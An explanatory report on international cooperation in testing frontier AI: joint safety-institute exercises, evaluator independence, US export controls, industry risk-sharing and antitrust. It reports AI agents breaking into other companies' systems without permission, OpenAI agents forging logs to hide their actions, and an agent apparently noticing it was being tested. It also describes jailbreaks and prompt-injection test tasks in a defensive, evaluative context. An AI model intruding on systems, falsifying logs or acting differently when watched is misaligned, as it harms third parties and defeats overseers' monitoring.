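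Safety research varies in how much it adds to capability, so partners can choose projects that add less. They should also ask whether the rival would have learned the same thing anyway, since a joint paper about a method that both already use gives neither an advantage. Losing some of a lead may be acceptable if the shared method makes safety enough easier to achieve to compensate for the loss, as in the simple race model.

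Limiting joint work to procedures, as RAND suggests, would avoid most of these calculations. It would also give engineers from the two countries fewer chances to build working relationships, and RAND's own account of the locks on nuclear weapons suggests that governments may need those relationships later.

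## Who gets to test the leading models?

Rivals who agree on a test need the developer's permission to run it on a closed model, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule the developer. The institutes that governments set up to test AI together have worked mostly with open-weight models.

### Ten members, without China

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed its founding document, a statement of intent on AI safety science, and were possible members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last open place instead. The other nine members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and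 the United States.

China did not sign the Seoul statement and has never been a member. The missing signature can't fully explain this, since Kenya became a member without having signed. The signatories, the United States and its partners, chose whom to add.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They agreed to work on safety research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting results, and information sharing, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They also issued a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. Several governments and charities committed more than $11 million to research on the dangers of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of children.

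### From "safety" to "measurement"

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that a draft document described the change as a "re-focus". Britain's institute, which had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, became the coordinator.

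The two leading members gave different reasons for the work. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents good testing as a way to win public trust, so that more people will adopt AI. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). That aim makes it hard to imagine China joining.

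In February 2026, after the name change, the members listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five open questions. One is whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. This question is still open, although the same governments had made assessing risk one of their main tasks in 2024.

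Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first best-practice document when they met again in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The Network advises evaluators to first write down the purpose of the test and exactly which ability it should measure. They should then pick an existing benchmark and check that it is neither too easy nor likely to be in the model's training data. Next, they should try different prompts, because a poor prompt can hide an ability. Finally, people should grade a sample of the answers to check whether the automatic grader can be trusted.

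This is sound advice for a new testing company, but the guide excludes tests of safeguards, tests of agents and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. A government worried about a dangerous model would want the results of all of these. Safeguards and agents were the subjects of the members' two largest joint exercises, so the guide leaves out much of what they had learned together.

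The gap may be temporary, because the members plan to work on agents next, and it's reasonable for a first guide to start with the simplest tests. But they published no new joint exercise between July 2025 and October 2026. The pause began five months before the renaming, so the renaming can't have caused all of it. In practice, the members have moved from testing models together to writing advice for others who test them.

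### One model, three scores

In the first joint exercise, a pilot in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. They wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same results, and they knew that some of the tests were too easy to reveal much about the model, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

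Singapore's team measured 89.9% on the mathematics test and the American team 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and read through the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their programs extracted the final number in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

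The reading comprehension scores differed for another reason. The model scored 82.7 when the American team gave it detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. It scored 73.3 with only basic instructions from the British team, and 77.5 with basic instructions and four examples from Singapore. None of the teams had made a mistake, since the American team came closer to measuring the best the model could do while the British team measured what it did with little help.

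Two tests of a single model gave scores nine points apart. Most readers who saw that gap between two models would conclude that one was clearly better. If American and Chinese institutes each tested a model and published only the score, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the methods. The institutes would also have to exchange their code and transcripts, which is easy for tests of school mathematics and much harder for tests involving biological weapons.

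### Ten languages and an out-of-date copyright

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. It tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in nine other languages, including Mandarin, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, for which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes or for private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, known as jailbreaking.

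Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. Australia repeated the tests in Mandarin, and Japan did so in Japanese. Speakers of each language and a third AI model then judged the answers.

The human judges found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, most often when a model gave a warning and then provided the harmful help anyway. For instance, when asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, one model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would require. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the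 human judge rejected it.

Even a perfect translation can change what a prompt tests. Canada's institute handled the Cantonese prompts and judged them by Canadian law. The copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about infringing it was no longer a request for anything illegal.

The scores come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few human judges. The scores are therefore more useful for learning what can go wrong in a multilingual test than for judging how safe either model was.

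### Testing agents

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests in nine languages on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the tests on hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report both sets of tests in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The United States did not take part, although the teams used CAISI's version of one of the two hacking benchmarks.

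In Singapore's part, the institutes wrote tools that simulated sending money or reading files. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to open a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. A third kind was vague enough that an agent might, for example, send private information to the wrong person.

The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. These rates are far lower than in the language exercise, but the models and tasks were different. On some harmless tasks, the institutes also counted an agent as having failed if it couldn't use its tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended this way, so the rates partly measure competence. An agent may therefore look safer in a later test only because it has become more skilful. Greater skill could also make it more dangerous, since it could complete frauds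 it would previously have abandoned.

Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a test. One invented personal details for a fake identity, then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real.

AI judges did worse here than in the language exercise. The two judges disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless.

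For the hacking tests, British, Australian and EU teams gave two open-weight models a series of puzzles, varying one setting at a time to see which mattered. The agents solved almost no more puzzles when the teams doubled the amount of text they could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words). Removing single tools made no significant difference either. But the agents ran into technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their abilities. A government that relied on such a test might wrongly conclude that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

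### Who ran the models?

An evaluator can take part in a test without being able to carry one out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority, and an evaluator can have a great deal of one and none of the other. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test requires.

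The researchers first looked at African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. In four of these, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In five, Africans designed the work but either depended on resources that others could withdraw or ran no models. In the remaining three, Africans controlled the design and at least part of the infrastructure.

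Researchers in Barcelona led one of the four projects that outsiders controlled. They adapted a model that reads ultrasound images of fetuses and tested it on scans from 120 patients in five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but the training and analysis took place in Spain. The work ran on one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware can't explain the division of labour.

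The African research community Masakhane chose the questions for its benchmark, Uhura, and translated them into six African languages. To test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it had to use the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. It could publish its results, but the companies could have ended its access at any time. By contrast, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI used a charity's grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end chips, and it trained and tested its own speech-recognition models.

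African evaluators who controlled only a test's design never reached more than partial independence. This is partly because Adan and colleagues include the ability to run and repeat a test in their definition of independence. The result also depends on how they classify resources. They count a grant as the evaluator's own because the funder can't withdraw it midway, but treat free computing credits as still under the provider's control. Grants and credits both run out, and none of the 12 projects documents a permanent computing budget.

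To find out whether the pattern was peculiar to poorer countries, the researchers then coded what each institute did in the three joint exercises. Ten members in the first two and nine in the third give 29 roles:

| Exercise | Led and ran models | Ran models without leading | Contributed, with no model runs on record | Role not documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | None | None | The other seven |
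| Languages, February 2025 | Japan, Singapore, UK | Australia | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | None |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Canada, Japan, Kenya | None |

In all eight cases where an institute led an exercise or part of one, it also ran models. Only five of the other 14 documented roles involved running a model. This result does not follow from the definitions, because an institute could have counted as a leader for writing the scoring rules while another ran the tests.

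### Kenya's ten tasks

Kenya's role grew from one exercise to the next. In the language exercise, its institute judged and analysed the Kiswahili answers, using results that Singapore had produced. The two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. In the agent exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks.

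Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Four non-lead institutes contributed substantially to the design, and Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice such errors but had little control over the judges.

Suppose a developer releases a new model and Kenya's institute wants to know whether the model will help a fraudster who writes in Kiswahili. The institute has the ten tasks, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. But Adan and colleagues found no dedicated computing power at the institute, and it has no documented right to use the exercise's tools again. If the model is closed, the institute also needs the developer's consent.

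Canada, like Kenya, has no record of running models in any exercise, and it is a rich country, so poverty alone does not explain the pattern. Its work on Cantonese and Farsi resembled Kenya's on Kiswahili. Both may have preferred to contribute languages and leave the computing to others, which can be a sensible way to save money. The documents do not show whether they chose this or had no alternative.

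The reports may also omit roles that existed, because the institutes that led the exercises may have described their own work more fully than everyone else's. The contracts between evaluators and companies are secret. Kenya's two exercises are also among the 12 African projects, so the joint exercises extend the African findings but don't independently confirm them. Adan and colleagues plan interviews, which could settle whether Kenya asked to run the models and whether anyone refused.

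They recommend that each participant lead at least one part of an exercise, get direct access to the models, and keep the right to reuse the tools. They also argue that more resources on the same terms would not give Kenya control. This is convincing for closed models, since the company can always withdraw access, but less so for open-weight models. Nobody can take back weights that Kenya has downloaded, and Singapore's testing software and the data from the language exercise are public. With a few good chips and the staff to use them, Kenya could repeat much of that exercise without asking anyone. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Australia, whose institute ran its own tests, drew on researchers from five organisations, including a university and a security company.

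### Nineteen days in June

A developer can give a government, a private evaluator or even a competitor access to a closed model before its release. Testing is more useful before release than after, because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. All the named models tested in the joint exercises were already public.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require companies to obtain a licence, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

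Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company needed a licence to export them or give any foreign person access, even one of its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a general rule.

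The government was concerned about the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and its rule was aimed at foreigners. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

The order went further than the existing rules on showing technology to foreign colleagues by covering mere use of a model, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Under it, a lawyer in Paris who asked Fable to summarise a contract would have received an American export. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had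 not reviewed it and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The Commerce Department first allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

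A foreign company that had built its products on Fable lost the model for 19 days. For foreign testers, the order's terms matter more than its length because it applied to any foreign person. On its face, a British or Japanese government expert would have needed an American licence, just as a Chinese one would. The order may have exempted allies, but it is secret, so outsiders can't check. When the government began to restore access, it started with American organisations. A foreign institute halfway through a month-long study would have had to stop, and might have resumed with a model whose safeguards had changed.

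The episode also made testing less voluntary, because a company that has watched a competitor lose two products has good reason to offer its next model. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

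People outside the United States can still benefit from these tests. If American officials discover that a model helps hackers and its developer fixes the fault, users in Nairobi are safer too. But the Kenyan government may never learn what the fault was or whether anyone tested the model in Kiswahili. The order gives the US government early access, while other governments have to persuade the developer to let them in or hope that US officials share their findings.

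### Testing the other side's models

American and Chinese organisations already test each other's models, but separately. In September 2025 CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compares three of the Chinese company's models with American ones. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

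Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, tested both countries' models for dangers such as hacking and deception. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it concluded that none had crossed its red lines, although some had reached its early-warning level.

These tests served different purposes. Lutnick presented CAISI's results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, while the Shanghai researchers rated every developer on the same scale of danger. The results can't be combined, because the testers used different questions and thresholds.

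Open weights make this kind of testing easier for the Americans. An American institute can download China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it on secret questions that its developer never sees. It can train the model to stop refusing, which reveals what information the model can give about a dangerous subject. It can also keep the copy and repeat the test on exactly the same model a year later.

A Chinese institute can't do any of this with the best American models, which are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Even a tester who reaches a model through another country has to send every question to the company's servers, and the company can close the account or update the model during the study. Chinese researchers can download American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo, but Ergo is further behind the best closed models than Kimi is. The American advantage in testing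 would shrink if Chinese companies kept their strongest models closed.

The United States can therefore learn a good deal about Chinese models without Beijing's help, so it has less reason to trade test results. But a Chinese tester's warning about a closed American model could achieve more than an American tester's warning about a downloadable Chinese model such as Kimi. If the American model could help someone build a weapon, telling the company might be enough to get it fixed for every user, whereas Kimi's developer could not recall the copies already downloaded.

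## Do competing companies share what they learn about risks?

In March 2025, six large American technology companies agreed to warn each other about certain dangers in frontier AI, and they have exchanged some warnings since. Outsiders don't know how many, or how serious they were. No Chinese developer belongs to the group.

### What a warning costs

Suppose a company discovers that criminals can get past its model's safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. It fixes the problem, and the criminals try a competitor's model instead. If the company warns the competitor, it can hope for a warning in return when the competitor finds the next trick. It also has some reason to want its rivals' models to be safe, because a disaster involving one chatbot could lead to strict new rules for every company.

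A company that warns its competitors about a new capability reveals its own progress, while a report about an attacker reveals little about the company. A report about a flaw could embarrass the company if it leaked, or help criminals who read it before everyone had fixed the problem.

Companies also worry about the law. The Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit through which the six companies exchange warnings, cautions in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties or legal liability. For example, companies would say less if taking part could require them to report to a regulator.

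A company may not want to be warned about a risk in its model, because if it releases the model anyway and someone gets hurt, the warning is evidence that it knew about the danger. Elon Musk has said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous" (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*).

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All the members signed the sharing agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of risk information:

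- flaws in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards or corrupt their training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the signs by which a company can recognise an attacker;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks can test its own model on them, or generate training examples that teach the model to resist them, but it may not use them to improve its product in general. This limit is easier to enforce for a file of jailbreaks than for a fact, because an engineer who reads about a competitor's new capability can't forget it when planning the next model.

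The Forum has set up legal and technical systems to keep the exchanges confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. In a February 2026 *Progress Update*, it reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum said the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

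This is good evidence that members use the agreement, but weak evidence that it works well. The Forum is assessing itself, and it has not published the number of warnings, the usual delay between discovery and warning, or an example of an attack that a warning prevented. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it. The same commenter thinks a private channel could still help, because a company's lawyers may let researchers send rivals findings that the lawyers would never approve for publication.

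It is no longer clear whether Amazon and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named all six companies as members in testimony to Congress in June, but by August the Forum's home page listed only the four founders. Amazon and Meta may have left, or the page may have been incomplete.

The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are outside the Forum, as are Musk's SpaceXAI and the French company Mistral. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but has not named any. The Chinese developers will probably soon face many of the dangers that members are discovering now.

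Chinese developers would be awkward partners for the Frontier Model Forum, because some members regard them as a threat. In April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began using the Forum to share signs that Chinese developers were distilling their models, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*. Distillation can be a safety problem, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it is also a commercial one. American companies that use the Forum to protect their products from Moonshot are unlikely to use it to warn Moonshot about a dangerous capability. US officials have nevertheless raised the idea of American and Chinese laboratories sharing information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

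### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, both companies temporarily eased some external safeguards for the tests. A developer can unknowingly train its model to do well on its own tests, so a competitor's tests may reveal faults that the developer has missed.

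OpenAI tested whether the Claude models obeyed a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, and whether they resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against their instructions. The models generally did well at following the right instructions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. They also often declined to answer when they were unsure, which can reduce correct answers as well as false ones. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 hard questions and gets 3 of the rest wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong. The first makes far fewer false statements but gives only 27 correct answers, compared with 70 from the second.

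VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Other developers could use this finding without access to anyone's model weights.

Asianet Newsable noted that the companies did not intend the exercise as a head-to-head comparison. They used different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. Because some safeguards were eased, the results described the models more than the products customers used. All the models were already public, so neither company could use its rival's findings to delay a launch.

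Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month that the two companies published the results. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The companies could evidently work together during a commercial dispute, but the dispute also shows that a developer takes a risk when it lets a competitor study its model closely.

### The agreement that fell through

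Early in 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed doing this again under a legally binding agreement, but the companies abandoned the talks after reaching the contract stage. Each would have run a series of tests on the other's released models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The draft excluded unreleased models, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which relays The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

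No reporting explains why. Ehsan suggests that the companies may have feared revealing their models' weaknesses, giving a rival material for distillation, or creating written warnings that could be used against them in court. The first two explanations seem weaker, because any paying customer can send questions to a released model, and the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation. Fear of liability fits better. A formal contract would have produced formal reports, and a company that ignored a report's warning would have been in a worse legal position than one that had never agreed to the tests.

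If liability was the obstacle, a law requiring every leading developer to accept such tests would remove the advantage of staying out. It would also make releasing a model more expensive, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. If two dominant companies approved each other's models, this might make it harder for others to enter the market and make no one much safer.

The idea has since become more popular. Musk made a similar proposal in September, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". But under the abandoned agreement, developers would still have relied on their own tests and those of governments and private evaluators before a launch.

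### What companies told the public

A company that won't share risk information privately with its rivals can still publish it. In 2026, four developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The table compares what became public.

| Developer | What became public | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four intrusions during cybersecurity tests, with an assessment of the models' behaviour | The company's own disclosures, July 30 to September 9 |
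| OpenAI | An intrusion in July by nearly 700 agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Details from OpenAI and outside researchers in late August |
| OpenAI | A takeover of a German website by agents in the spring | A Reuters report on September 4 |
| Meta | An intrusion into another company during a test | Confirmed in August |
| Google | Intrusions into three companies during tests | Confirmed in September |

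Anthropic's account is the most useful to other developers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning not what the developer intended, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Other developers could check the connections in their own test systems and test whether their models make the same mistake.

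OpenAI's case raised a different concern, because the agents at Hugging Face had forged logs to hide what they had done. A developer that relies on logs to monitor its agents would want to know this quickly, but the details came out more than a month after some of the events. The public learned about the German website from journalists, months after the takeover. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) brought the other two companies' incidents to a wide audience.

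These disclosures reached Chinese developers, small companies and customers, who would not have received a warning sent only to Forum members. Publication also carries less legal risk than a private exchange, since a company can publish without agreeing on anything with a competitor. But a public report has to leave out details that attackers could use, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptography findings in December. The company also chooses what to report, and may wait until it has prepared for bad publicity.

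The Forum's members could have combined the two methods by warning each other first and publishing later. The Forum had already helped Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks and criminal activity that the two companies were describing in public reports. The 2025 agreement may not cover a badly configured test, because a mistaken internet connection is a fault in the developer's procedures rather than a capability of concern, such as a model's ability to break into a network. Such mistakes may be among the most useful things to share, because a competitor can check for them in an afternoon and learns almost nothing about how to build a better model.

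### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Two companies that share details of a jailbreak and then fix their models separately still compete as hard as before. The risk to competition grows if one tells the other that its next model has a dangerous capability and that extra tests will delay the launch until March, because the other then knows it can take its time. If the companies then agree that neither will launch before March, they have jointly decided when customers get a better product.

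*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers filed a lawsuit on September 18, 2026, accusing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. On September 12, Dario Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

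The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They are also asking for triple damages, so if a jury found that there was an illegal agreement, the companies would owe three times what it had cost customers. A lawyer reading this complaint might well advise a client to say less to competitors, even about subjects the case does not cover.

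The companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity in Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

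Companies probably don't need so much legal protection to share warnings about risks. Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission concluded that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to break competition law. Such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. Companies can also register a joint research venture with the government, which limits any damages under competition law to the actual harm.

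The two agencies are updating their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies could specify that companies may share information about flaws, attacks and test results, but not launch dates. That would help cautious lawyers, but it would not settle whether companies should be allowed to slow down together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that question to a panel of contributors in November. Even if competition law allows it, a warning to a Chinese company could still fall under American export rules.

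### What the nuclear industry did

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 caused no confirmed deaths, but it frightened the industry into changing how it shared information. By December, American operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and rate what they see. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

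The pressure can be severe. In 1987 the government regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after it found operators asleep on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management so strongly that it helped to force out the top executives. The industry reasoned that an accident at one plant could lead the public to reject them all, an idea Rees put in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

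The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators to extend this approach across borders. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, during the Cold War. Its members have included American, Soviet and later Chinese operators, who visit and review each other's plants and exchange reports on accidents and near misses.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They want it to set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and certify auditors. The companies began talks before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The White House had considered creating a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of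 Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves, though other officials distrust their wish to coordinate.

The planned body would lack a regulator's support, which Askell and colleagues think helped INPO succeed. The new body is modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers, but FINRA itself answers to a government agency. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies would have no government oversight and have not said what enforcement powers the new body would have.

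The new body would also have a narrower membership than INPO, to which every American nuclear operator belongs. 李 reports that it is not expected to assess Meta or many open-weight developers in its first round. Some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to competitors, especially those who release open models. Another weakness is that the Frontier Model Forum passes on only what its members choose to send, whereas INPO's engineers walk through the plant and can find problems that its managers haven't noticed or would rather not mention.

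Inspectors of AI companies would also have fewer reliable measures. Nuclear operators can count unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses, and compare them from year to year. AI developers could count intrusions or successful jailbreaks, but those numbers depend heavily on how hard someone looks, so a company with good monitoring might report more incidents than a careless one.

A law could give inspectors access and make membership compulsory, but it would be much harder to recreate the commercial conditions of 1979. Most American power companies then had a local monopoly, so a company in Ohio could send an engineer to help a plant in Pennsylvania without losing customers. American and Soviet operators could also help each other ten years later without losing customers, whereas American and Chinese AI companies often want to sell to the same people.

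## Will governments warn each other about AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. By early December neither had said publicly who would answer an alert or how serious an incident must be to justify one, and there was no public evidence that either had sent an alert.

### From Geneva to Washington

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI. On May 14, 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

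The leaders achieved a little more in Lima that November, when they jointly stated a limit on AI by affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either country, since neither was publicly planning to hand that decision to a machine. They also did not agree on a way to check compliance.

Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two leaders did not yet make the arrangement formal.

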